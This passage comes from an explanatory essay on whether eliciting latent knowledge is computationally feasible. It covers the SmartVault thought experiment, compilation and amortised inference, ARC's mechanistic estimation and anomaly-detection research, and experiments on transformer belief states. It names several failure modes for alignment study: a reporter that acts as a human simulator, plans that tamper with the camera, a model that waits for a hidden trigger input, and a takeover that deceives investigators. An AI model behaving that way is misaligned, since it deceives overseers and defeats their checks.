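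The SmartVault's owner has a harder question, because the answer depends on the sensor readings. "If readings r₁ to r₄₀ occur, there was a theft" is the same statement as the clause "not r₁ or not r₂ or … or not r₄₀ or theft". There are far too many combinations of readings to store the answers in a table. Darwiche and Marquis cite a classic result that, unless NP is contained in a class called P/poly, no method can compile every formula into a polynomial-size form that lets us decide in polynomial time whether a given clause follows from the formula.

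The proof uses a single large formula to encode every 3-SAT formula with a given number of variables. With 100 variables, there are about 1.3 million possible clauses on three different variables. The large formula has a switch for each clause and requires the clause to be true whenever its switch is on. We can then test any 3-SAT formula by checking whether the switches for its clauses can all be on together. They can, unless the large formula implies the clause "at least one of these switches is off". A compiled form of the large formula that made such implications quick to check would therefore give a quick way to solve every 3-SAT problem with 100 variables.

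This is close to the reporter's situation. We can build a Bayesian network with 100 coins and a node for each of the 1.3 million clauses, and let the video show that certain clause nodes equal 1. Each video can then produce a different satisfiability problem, even though the network never changes.

*P/poly* contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time with *advice*, an extra string of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the input. *Compilability Classes* explains that the advice may be arbitrarily hard to compute. The compiled form of the big formula would be advice of this kind, since it depends only on the number of variables.

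Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved that if NP is contained in P/poly, then the *polynomial hierarchy* collapses to its second level. NP, on the first level, contains questions about whether something exists, such as a plan that opens the vault. A question on the second level is "Is there a way to guard the vault such that, for every plan a thief might try, the diamond stays safe?" Each higher level adds one more phrase, alternating between "there is" and "for every". If the hierarchy collapsed, we could rewrite a question with any fixed number of these phrases as one with only two. Small circuits for NP problems would allow this because "for every plan there is a response" could become "there is a small circuit that gives a response to every plan", which puts "there is" first. Most complexity theorists consider this collapse very unlikely, but nobody has ruled it out.

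If the owner may ask about any logical formula, preparation helps even less. Arteche Echeverría notes that this problem has no efficient compiled form unless P = NP. All the difficulty can lie in the question itself, such as whether some long formula is always true, and we can't do that work before we see the question.

These are again worst-case results, so a particular predictor might still compile well, and they apply only to exact answers.

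### Training on imagined worlds

*Amortised inference* gives up exactness. A computer generates many imaginary worlds by forward sampling and records both the latent variables and the observations in each. It then trains a neural network to predict the latent variables from the observations. Frazier, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation*, study the following version:

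1. Draw the latent variables z from the model.
2. Generate an observation x from z.
3. Repeat this N times, then train a network q to minimise the loss

L = −(1/N) × Σ log q(zᵢ | xᵢ).

The loss is low when the network gives a high probability to the latent values that produced each observation. With unlimited samples, it equals a constant plus the average, over observations, of the *KL divergence* from the true conditional distribution to the network's answer. This measure of difference is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Training therefore pushes the network toward correct inference without anyone having to do the inference first.

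In the small vault, about 975 of 1,000 imaginary worlds show a diamond, and 25 of those contain a theft. If the network outputs a 5% probability of theft whenever a world shows a diamond, its average loss on these worlds is 0.127. The loss is lowest, at 0.119, when it outputs 2.6%.

Doing the work during training can save a lot of time. *Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure* (2026) reports close agreement with Stan, a standard sampling program, on statistical models with more than 6,500 unknown quantities. In one case, training took about 12 hours on a desktop graphics processor. The network then needed about 4 seconds for a dataset that took Stan 35 minutes, so after about 21 datasets it would have taken less total time than Stan, including training. The network slightly underestimated two of the quantities.

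Training is also starting to need less computation. In *It Just Takes Two*, Wehenkel, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) trained a network to summarise sets of at most two observations and found that it also worked on sets of thousands. In *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, Ko and Domke (2026) trained one network to work with many models by giving it a description of the model along with the data.

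How many simulations the network needs for training depends on how much data it will be given. Frazier and colleagues tested this on a model of tiny flaws in steel, with 1,000 observations per dataset. When the network was trained on 1,000 simulations, its 80% intervals contained the true value 97% of the time, so they were much too wide. With a million simulations, they contained it 80% of the time. An older method, which keeps only simulations that resemble the data, used more than ten million simulations for a single dataset.

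### Where the network's errors come from

The error of an amortised answer has two parts, which *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) named the *approximation gap* and the *amortisation gap*. The approximation gap is the error left in the best answer of the permitted form. Suppose the diamond is equally likely to be on its pedestal or in a van 1,000 metres away, and the network may answer only with a bell curve. With the loss above, the best bell curve is centred midway, 500 metres from either place the diamond could be.

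The amortisation gap is the additional error from using one network for all observations instead of finding the best permitted answer for each. If the best bell curve for a video has an error of 0.3 and the network's answer has an error of 0.5, the amortisation gap is 0.2. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) reports that both gaps contribute significantly in practice.

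A persistent amortisation gap also affects a model trained together with its inference network. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) finds that the gap leaves a residual error that shrinks only with the square root of the gap, so a gap 100 times smaller would reduce the error only tenfold.

One remedy is to start from the network's answer and improve it for the particular video, but this adds computation to each question. *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (2026) combines fast neural updates with repeated sampling for large networks of variables. The method gives accurate results in three experiments, but errors in the learned updates can bias the answer no matter how long the sampling runs.

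Theorems about amortised inference do not remove these doubts, because they tend to assume that training succeeds. *AIM* (2026) proves that a network's answers concentrate on the true values as data accumulate, if the network's error on the observed data goes to zero. The theorem does not establish how large a network has to be to meet this condition, which is the main question for hard world models.

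Frazier and colleagues warn that a network may answer badly when the real data look unlike most of its training data, which is a further problem for the SmartVault. If clever tampering occurs in one imaginary world in a trillion, a billion training worlds have only a 0.1% chance of containing an example. Yet a search for plans that look good on video may select a plan that involves this tampering. Because the predictor accepts any sequence of actions, the owner could draw the training plans from the search itself, which would make tampering much more common in the training data. This would help less if a later, stronger search found new kinds of tampering.

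### Why training cannot invert a one-way function

Suppose a machine in the vault picks a random 128-bit number z, computes f(z) for some one-way function f, and displays the result to the camera. We can generate as many correct pairs of z and f(z) as we want by forward sampling. But if a network could learn from these pairs to recover z from f(z), training and running it would be an efficient way to invert f, which contradicts the assumption that f is one-way.

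Unlimited training time would not necessarily help either. Once training ends, the network is a fixed circuit. Cryptographers often assume that no polynomial-size circuit can compute certain functions, however much work went into designing it. A polynomial-size network could not compute such a function either.

The failure would be visible in the loss. Assume that f never gives the same output for two inputs, so that a perfect network would have a loss of zero. If no network of feasible size can guess z correctly with a probability above 2⁻⁶⁴, the average loss of any such network is at least 64 bits. (With a lower average loss, guesses drawn from the network's own distribution would be right more often than that.)

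Preparation helps a little. In 1980 Martin Hellman found a way to invert a function with N possible inputs by doing about N steps of work in advance and storing a table of about N^(2/3) entries. Each later inversion takes about N^(2/3) steps. For a 128-bit input, the table still needs about 5 × 10²⁵ entries, and each inversion takes about as many steps.

Public-key encryption is different, because a small network that gives the right answers does exist, but finding it would take too much computation. The world model can encrypt messages with a public key, and a network containing the matching private key could decrypt them. But anyone with the public key can generate unlimited pairs of messages and encrypted texts, so if such pairs were enough to train a decrypting network, the encryption would not be secure.

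*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) shows that a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, can contain a one-way function f. Gupta and colleagues construct a distribution over pairs of a hidden string s and a visible encoding of f(s). They encode each bit of f(s) as a tiny shift of finely spaced numbers, so that a polynomial-size network can guide the removal of noise at every step and new samples can be generated in polynomial time. But if one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can accurately sample the hidden part for at least 90% of the observations. If some one-way function takes exponential time to invert, rejection sampling is close to the best possible method in general.

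### Learning from worlds instead of a description

A reasoner normally starts with a description of the world, such as a logical formula. In *Learning to Reason*, Khardon and Roth (1994) instead give it access to the world itself, for instance through examples of situations that occur. The learner is judged only on its answers to later questions, so it does not have to reconstruct the formula. They give an efficient learner for a class of formulas that have no efficient reasoning algorithm when the reasoner is given the formula. They also give one for a class that nobody knew how to learn in the traditional sense.

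Examples can be more useful than a complete description because each one is an assignment that satisfies the formula, and finding even one such assignment from the formula can be NP-hard. A learner gets these assignments by observing the world, without having to compute them.

A basic theorem in this setting needs only random examples. Let Q be a finite set of statements. The learner stores m independently drawn worlds, where

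m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln |Q| + ln (1/δ)),

and declares a statement to be always true if it holds in every stored world. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner accepts every statement in Q that is always true and rejects every one that fails in more than a fraction ε of worlds. To prove this, consider a statement that fails in more than a fraction ε of worlds. It holds in all m stored worlds with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). Adding this up over all the statements in Q gives at most δ.

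With 100 yes-or-no variables there are 3¹⁰⁰ clauses, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, because each variable can appear, appear negated, or be absent. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁶, about 124,000 stored worlds are enough for all of them. The learner may be wrong about a clause that fails in fewer than 0.1% of worlds, so this does not contradict the negative results on compilation.

For detailed observations, this exception makes the guarantee useless. Suppose a particular set of 40 sensor readings never occurs in the stored worlds. Then the learner accepts both "if these readings occur, there was a theft" and "if these readings occur, there was no theft", because neither has a counterexample. Rejection sampling fails for the same reason. The learner is useful for general rules, such as "the door never opens while the alarm is on", and for observations common enough to appear in its sample.

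### What each route costs

| Route | Work before the questions | What has to be stored | Work per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | None | The model | Exact inference, which can take exponential time |
| Compilation | Can be exponential | A compiled form, which is exponentially large for some models | Usually proportional to the size of the form, with an exact answer |
| Amortised inference | Many forward samples and the training of a network | The network | One pass through the network, with no guarantee for hard or unusual cases |
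| Learning from stored worlds | About (1/ε) × (ln \|Q\| + ln (1/δ)) samples | The sampled worlds | One check per stored world, unreliable for rare observations |

Only amortised inference looks promising for a large predictor. The reporter would add one pass through a network to each answer, and the owner could choose a network small enough to stay within the competitive limits. Each training example requires about one forward run of the predictor, so the training budget limits how rare an event the reporter can learn about.

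All this assumes that someone can run the predictor forwards from its latent variables. That is easy for a Bayesian network, but a neural network that maps earlier frames directly to later ones may have no separate step that samples the latent variables.

### Labels in the wrong language

Forward sampling also provides labels only for the predictor's own variables. If the SmartVault's predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, an amortised network could learn the probability that a given arrangement of carbon is at a given point, but it would not learn from this which arrangements count as "the diamond" or which points count as "inside the vault". The direct translator needs functions that turn the predictor's variables into human ones, and Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no precise way to specify these functions, or even to show why they should exist.

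If people label the imaginary worlds from the generated video alone, they will label what the video seems to show, and the network will learn to be a human simulator. Showing them the same world from a hidden camera would help, but generating that view raises the translation problem again, because we would have to know which variables describe the room and which describe the image on a fake screen. Real episodes in which someone later inspects the vault provide labels in human terms, but only for events that people can check, and on those the human simulator can score as well as the direct translator.

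Another option is to build a predictor whose variables have human-readable names from the start. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes "Scientist AI", in which an inference network learns from samples of a world model, so that most of the computation needed to answer queries happens during training. In the version described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), each latent variable is a statement in ordinary language that is either true or false. The training data distinguish "someone claimed that the diamond is safe" from "the diamond is safe", so that the system treats the second as a fact to infer rather than as something people say.

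If this works, forward samples would come with labels that people can read. But a variable may not track the fact it names, so training would still have to prevent "the diamond is safe" from coming to mean "the diamond looks safe to people". This approach would also replace the predictor, whereas ARC wanted a method that could extract knowledge from whatever predictor ordinary training produces.

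## Can answers be estimated without solving the hard problem?

In its current research, ARC keeps the predictor that ordinary training produces and tries to build an explanation of it while it trains. A program would use the explanation to estimate how the network behaves. The explanation could be as large as the network and written in a formal language, and it does not have to make sense to a person. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the goal is for these estimates to be at least as accurate as those obtained by running the network on random inputs for the same length of time.

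ARC mainly wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, which may be too rare to show up in tests. Its example is a program that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Suppose each condition holds for one random input in a million, and we know from the model's structure that the three are independent. The probability that all three hold is then

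10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Estimating the probability of a catastrophe by running the model would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs, because a smaller sample would probably contain no catastrophes. Estimating the probability of each of the three conditions separately takes about a million inputs, or 3 × 10⁶ in total. The result is rough, since a million inputs contain on average only one that meets a given condition, but using one fact about the model's structure reduces the work by a factor of about 300 billion.

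### Reasoning from structure

A *mechanistic estimator* works out a network's average behaviour from its structure, without assuming that unseen cases resemble the ones it has tried. Suppose a network takes n yes-or-no inputs and a simple analysis suggests that its output averages 0. We run it on 100 different combinations of inputs and get 1 every time. Someone who relies on sampling would conclude that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimator changes its estimate only for those 100 combinations and gives 100/2ⁿ, which is nearly 0 if n is large. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator can give 1 only once it has that explanation.

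This rule is meant to keep us from trusting a model just because it behaved well in tests. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, also applies it to every part of a model. If two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, for example, we may not assume they are correlated on others. By this standard, we would have to derive even the three one-in-a-million probabilities above from the model's structure.

ARC's reason for thinking that such an estimator can keep up with sampling is that any large surprise should have a cause. Suppose a simple analysis predicts that a circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 random inputs would reveal the difference. One possible cause is that parts of the circuit share an input, as in

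(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃).

Each bracket is true 1/4 of the time, so multiplying their probabilities gives an estimate of 1/16. But the whole expression is true when all three inputs are true, which happens 1/8 of the time. An explanation that records the shared input lets the estimator correct the estimate.

Another possible cause is that only 10 of the 100 inputs matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The explanation then records which inputs matter, and the estimator tries all 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only 512, it counts half of the rest as 1. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. Knowing the structure doesn't help much here because the remaining values follow no pattern. ARC therefore aims only to match sampling in general, although it expects a method that always matches sampling to do much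 better than sampling on trained networks, which have more structure.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's conjecture is called the *matching sampling principle*. Let M(c, x) be a network's output, where c is a context, such as a particular situation, and x is random. We want to know the average output over x for a given c. According to the principle, every type of network has a mechanistic estimator, and every individual network has an explanation at most about as long as its list of parameters, such that for any tolerance ε:

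- the estimator takes about as long as running the network on 1/ε² random inputs;
- its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the output, which is the squared error of 1/ε² random samples.

With ε = 0.01, the estimator has as much time as 10,000 runs take. If half the outputs are yes and half are no, the estimator's typical error may be half a percentage point.

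The context prevents the explanation from simply containing the answer, because the same explanation has to work for far more contexts than anyone could list. The conjecture is still not fully formal, because ARC has no precise definition of "mechanistic".

The principle is consistent with the #P-hardness of counting because it requires only the accuracy of sampling, not an exact count. In the earlier example, only one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ assignments satisfies the formula, so sampling almost always gives 0. The true fraction is p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so an estimate of 0 has a squared error of p², while the principle allows ε² × p × (1 − p). An estimate of 0 is therefore accurate enough until 1/ε² reaches about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and by then the estimator's time budget is large enough to try every assignment.

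The same leniency makes the principle weak for inferring causes, because the probability of a theft given a video is one tiny probability divided by another. With the 40 unpredictable readings from the rejection sampling example, 10,000 samples will almost certainly estimate both as 0, so an estimator that only matches sampling gives 0/0. To be useful, it would have to do as well as sampling with about 100 million times as many samples. Dagum and Luby's theorem rules out doing this efficiently for every network unless P = NP, so the estimator would need to exploit structure in the particular network.

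### Explaining a network while it trains

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version of the principle, in which an explaining algorithm runs alongside training, uses the same random choices, and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. That constant could be larger than one, but even if the algorithm takes only as long as training, the total time doubles. ARC considers this 100% overhead well worth accepting to avoid catastrophe, though it once hoped that training a reporter would add only 10%.

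Someone can in principle scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell from the finished code how it works. For this reason, ARC wants to watch training and record structure as it forms.

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022) introduced the idea that explaining a model takes little more computation than finding it. This would follow if explanations always had fewer parameters than the models they explain, because a search could then find both in parallel without taking much longer. But some explanations are longer than the thing they explain. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, and the rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down. Two distant cells can be correlated because small patterns called *gliders* travel from one to the other. Another correlation might depend on a pattern of 250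 cells, which takes more bits to describe than the rules do.

Such a pattern can cause a noticeable correlation only if it often arises by chance in the simulation, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should find it too. ARC conjectured that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. At the time, ARC had neither a clear counterexample nor a strong argument that the conjecture holds in the worst case.

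### Results for random problems

ARC's main results so far concern problems with no learned structure. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) covers several problems that involve the average of a product of random factors:

- *Random half-spaces:* the probability that a random direction is within 90 degrees of each of k other random directions.
- *Random 3-SAT formulas:* the fraction of assignments that satisfy a formula with randomly chosen clauses.
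- *Random permanents:* the permanent of a table of random zeros and ones.

The method multiplies the factors together one at a time. The exact product would soon become too complicated to store, so after each step the method keeps a simplified version, chosen to preserve what is likely to matter when it multiplies in the remaining factors. For half-spaces, the simplified version is a polynomial of low degree. The method matches sampling, up to logarithmic factors, for half-spaces and 3-SAT formulas, but does worse for permanents of matrices of zeros and ones.

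For tables of random +1s and −1s, an estimator can easily beat sampling without computing anything about the particular table. The permanent of a 20 by 20 table of this kind is the sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, each equal to +1 or −1. Most of them cancel, so their average is typically only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ away from zero. A million randomly chosen products estimate this average to within about 0.001, so an estimator that always answers "zero" is typically more than a million times as accurate.

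The strongest result is for *multilayer perceptrons* with random weights. In these networks, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and usually replaces negative results with zero. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output without running the network on any inputs.

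For example, suppose a neuron's weighted sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After negative values become zero, its average output is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40. If a neuron in the next layer gives two such neurons weights of 0.5 and −0.2, the average of its weighted sum is

0.5 × 0.40 − 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.12.

In later layers the sums follow a bell curve only approximately, so the algorithm tracks *cumulants*. These include means and covariances, as well as higher-order numbers that measure departures from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants gives a better estimate in wide networks but takes more computation.

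For networks with n neurons per layer, Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, a large n, polynomial functions in place of the step that sets negative values to zero, and a squared error of at most about 1/n².

In experiments on ordinary networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised them for the hardware.

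The algorithm's advantage is larger for rare events. In one test with four hidden layers, it used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. With that many samples, random sampling is less accurate than guessing a probability of zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's relative error was under 30% for events 100 times rarer, about 1 in 570,000. Inferring causes requires this kind of improvement, although detailed evidence can be far less probable than that.

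In June 2026 ARC opened a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve its estimates for random networks. None of these results tests whether explanations can be found with a reasonable amount of computation, because random networks have no learned structure to explain.

### Trained networks

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and updating an explanation after each step of training is the inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder. Training can create important patterns that involve many neurons at once, which an algorithm that tracks only low-order cumulants will miss. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates became less reliable once the network was no longer random.

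ARC has made partial progress on networks with a very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. It has also studied some tiny networks in which all the weights are trained. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) describes three that find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate of the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
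| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Much more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that matches sampling |

For the smallest network, ARC divided the possible inputs into regions where the output follows a simple formula and checked each region. It calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which would take tens of thousands of samples to measure. This approach doesn't scale because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps in the computation. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

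In the largest of the three, ARC found neurons that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest number when one is left out. It used this idea to hand-build a network that is 99% accurate. But it could not turn its partial understanding into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy, and said that doing so would be a major breakthrough. In August 2026, in the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, ARC still said that explaining the AlgZoo models, which are billions of times smaller than the largest language models, would be a huge milestone.

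Winer says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case in which structure has to be found and given to an estimator. ARC's best guess is that an explanation should be a kind of compression, such as a short program that generates the network's structure. Winer expects good small examples to help a great deal and would see continued failure to find any as a serious warning sign.

Earlier experiments on language models also gave mixed results. *Low probability estimation in language models* compares *importance sampling*, which samples more of the inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for this, with *activation extrapolation*, which estimates the probability of a rare output from the pattern of the network's internal activity. Hilton (2025), in the talk *Low probability estimation*, reported that methods using the network's internals beat ordinary sampling. But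 David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher whose critical posts ARC recommends to its readers, points out that the method closest to ARC's ideas did worse than importance sampling.

### Real inputs and the odds of success

Real inputs raise another difficulty, because nobody has a formula for what people will type into a chatbot. Matolcsi (2025), in *Low Probability Estimation*, imagines a model that behaves catastrophically if a message is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Suppose each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled messages. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with probability

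(2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹².

If they always occur together, the probability is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. No analysis of the model's structure can determine the correlation, because it depends on what people write.

ARC proposes to learn about the inputs from samples while still analysing the model mechanistically. Winer argues that sampling the inputs is safe because nothing has optimised the outside world to fool us, whereas training may have optimised the model to do so. ARC has spent very little time on the details. It also says that its estimates only need to reflect the model's own knowledge of the inputs. Matolcsi spent a year at ARC trying to understand what this means and still couldn't explain it.

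Wu and colleagues call the matching sampling principle bold. It implies, for example, that we could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He gives "less than 50-50" odds that finding the explanations is not much harder than finding the phenomena. The main encouragement comes from mathematics, where people have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand too. This is limited evidence about trained networks, because the phenomena that people find by hand may be unusually easy to explain.

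Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Those goals include automatically finding explanations for networks trained on real-world data, and using those explanations to answer questions that are intractable to answer by sampling. If the approach fails, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

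### From an average to one situation

The SmartVault's owner wants to know whether one particular plan will lose the diamond. Even with a perfect estimate that one plan in a thousand loses it, the owner would not know whether this plan is one of them.

We could treat the plan as the context c and average only over what remains random. But the matching sampling principle limits the error only on average over random contexts. ARC accepts that no estimator can be accurate for every context, since a context could be an arbitrary program that the explanation does not cover. An estimator that is badly wrong about one plan in a million has a tiny average error, but the vault's search can select for those plans, just as it can select for tampering.

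We would also need to choose the right quantity to estimate. A reply in the discussion of *Returning to ARC* suggests estimating the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. This estimate should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, unless the takeover would also deceive the investigators.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes ARC's 2022 idea of using explanations to detect tampering in individual cases by its mechanism. We first explain why the predictor forecasts a picture of the diamond when there is no tampering. The explanation might be that the camera records light from a stable arrangement of atoms. We then check whether the same explanation applies to a new plan. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but the arrangement of atoms changes, so the explanation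 fails.

Harmless events can be unusual too. In Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), a robber attacks with a swarm of tiny robots, and the vault's AI defends the diamond with its own swarm. The diamond stays safe, but for an unusual reason. Matolcsi suspects that even a new type of drill could cause a false alarm, while others at ARC expected false alarms only in stranger situations. No working algorithm exists to test this on, and Winer says nobody has even turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture.

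An average can also miss a danger that depends on one specific input. Suppose a model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit number. If nobody knows the factors, any distribution of test inputs we construct will almost certainly assign them negligible probability. Even a perfect estimate of the average danger would be close to zero, and training the model to lower that estimate would probably have no effect. ARC acknowledges this problem, and Matolcsi knows of no proposed solution.

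A model with such a plan may itself estimate how likely it is to see the signal it is waiting for. Matolcsi argues that we should look for this estimate in the computation where the model makes its plan, not in the distribution of inputs that the plan is about. Extracting the estimate is then the original ELK problem.

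## Do trained models hold content that takes extra computation to reach?

Trained networks often hold information that they fail to give when someone asks for it, and more computation recovers some of it. But most of the failures that researchers have measured involve questions that need very little computation, so they are not examples of intractable inference. Such a failure can have several causes:

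- *Poor storage:* the network's parameters lack the information, or hold it in a form that helps with only some questions.
- *Poor training:* a network of this kind could compute the answer from what it has stored, but training did not produce the procedure.
- *Too little depth:* the answer takes more steps in a row than the network performs before it answers.
- *Computational hardness:* no efficient procedure finds the answer, however long the network works.

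### What a transformer can compute before it answers

Most language models are *transformers*, networks that process all the tokens of a text in parallel through a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token, using the lists for that token and the tokens before it. After one pass through the layers, the model outputs the next token. A longer text requires more parallel computation, but the number of layers stays the same.

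William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that this limits what one pass can do. If the network stores its numbers with limited precision, one pass can only solve problems in a class called *TC⁰*. These are the problems that circuits of polynomial size and fixed depth can solve when their gates can check whether most of their inputs are 1. Such circuits can multiply large numbers and sort long lists, but they probably can't follow a long chain of steps that depend on one another. For example, if a ball is under one of five cups and a text lists a thousand swaps, finding where the ball ends up takes a thousand easy steps. TC⁰ circuits can't do this for lists of every length unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it. Most complexity theorists doubt that the two are equal.

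A model can get around the limit by writing down the ball's position after each swap. Each written token becomes input to the next pass, so a thousand passes can carry out a thousand dependent steps. Merrill and Sabharwal later worked out how much this written reasoning adds for an input of n tokens:

| Tokens of reasoning before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
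| About log n | Slightly more |
| Proportional to n | Also anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can track, such as the cups |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

The last two rows assume a slightly modified transformer. With enough written reasoning, a model could do filtering and smoothing in any hidden Markov model of manageable size, but it could not do exact inference in every Bayesian network unless P = NP. These theorems describe what a transformer can compute with some choice of parameters, on inputs of any length. Training may not find those parameters, and many real questions need far less computation than the limit allows.

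### Tracking hidden states

If we train a predictor on sequences from a hidden process that we designed, we can calculate the ideal belief about the hidden state and look for it in the activations. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this with small transformers and hidden Markov models in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They fitted a linear function from the activations to the ideal beliefs. A linear function only multiplies and adds, so it can do little inference itself. For a process with three hidden states, the ideal beliefs form a fractal, which the function recovered from 64 activations. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, the fractal disappeared.

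Their other process repeats a cycle of two random bits and a third bit that is 1 only if the first two differ. A reader of the sequence has to work out where it is in the cycle. There are 36 possible beliefs, and many of them lead to the same forecast for the next bit. The network still represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its activations matched distances between ideal beliefs closely (R² = 0.95), and distances between next-bit forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31). But the linear function worked only when it read all the layers together, because the last layer had dropped some distinctions. A reporter that read only the last layer would therefore miss beliefs that the network had already computed. It could recover them by reading the earlier layers too, without further inference.

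In a harder test, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, began each sequence with a description of a new random five-state hidden Markov model, so the network could not memorise the answers. They compared the network's uncertainty at each step with that of exact filtering. They also switched off *attention*, the mechanism that brings in information from other tokens, in the top two layers of a second network.

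| Readings in the sequence | Average error, full network | Average error, no attention in top two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (as in training) | 0.000075 bits | 0.0016 bits |
| 30 | 0.0125 bits | 0.56 bits |
| 50 | 0.029 bits | 1.79 bits |

The full network has only 2.68 million parameters, and its error grows smoothly past the training length, so it seems to have learned something close to the filtering recursion. An LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sequence one step at a time, had an error of about 0.41 bits despite having more parameters. Each filtering update takes only about 25 multiplications for the hidden states, so the LSTM's failure comes from its architecture and training. The transformer's success is also limited evidence, because with five randomly connected states, the current state soon depends very little on earlier ones. A network can then do well using recent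 readings alone, which would not work for the cups.

Exact beliefs take many numbers to represent when many hidden things change at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five hidden processes in parallel and combined their outputs into a single token. An exact joint belief about all five takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers, while five separate beliefs take only 10. If the processes are independent, the separate beliefs lose no information. The trained network used about 11 dimensions.

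They then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes separate beliefs inaccurate. For example, suppose a screen shows the results of two fair coin flips correctly with probability 0.8 and otherwise shows a random pair. If it shows two heads, the probability of two heads is 0.85, and each of the other three combinations has probability 0.05. Each coin on its own is heads with probability 0.90. A network that stores only those two figures and multiplies them would put the chance of two tails at 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, but the correct figure is 0.05. The product is too low because a random pair can make both readings wrong at once.

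At every noise level, the networks first settled on about 10 dimensions, within a few hundred training steps. With a lot of noise they later expanded and recovered some of the lost accuracy, but with 20% noise they stayed close to the smaller representation. Shai and colleagues found similar results in networks wide enough for the full joint belief, so the bias toward the smaller representation comes from training rather than from computational hardness. In a larger world, the network could not hold the joint belief, because a hundred such processes would need about 5 × 10⁴⁷ numbers for it, compared with 200 for the separate beliefs. These results are the best experimental support for expecting predictors to approximate. If they do, an honest reporter would report the 0.01.

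It is less clear how well these findings carry over to ordinary language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had the language model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while nudging its activations in one of eight directions at each token. The directions were arranged in a ring, and from one token to the next the direction usually stayed the same but sometimes moved to a neighbour. A transformer with 110 million parameters then learned from the text alone. A linear function of its activations identified the current direction for 57.7% of tokens, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer. Inference over eight states takes little computation, so computational hardness doesn't explain why the transformer fell short of the ideal observer. The ideal observer knows exactly how Gemma writes under each nudge, whereas the transformer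 had to learn this from about 100 million tokens.

### Facts that work in only one direction

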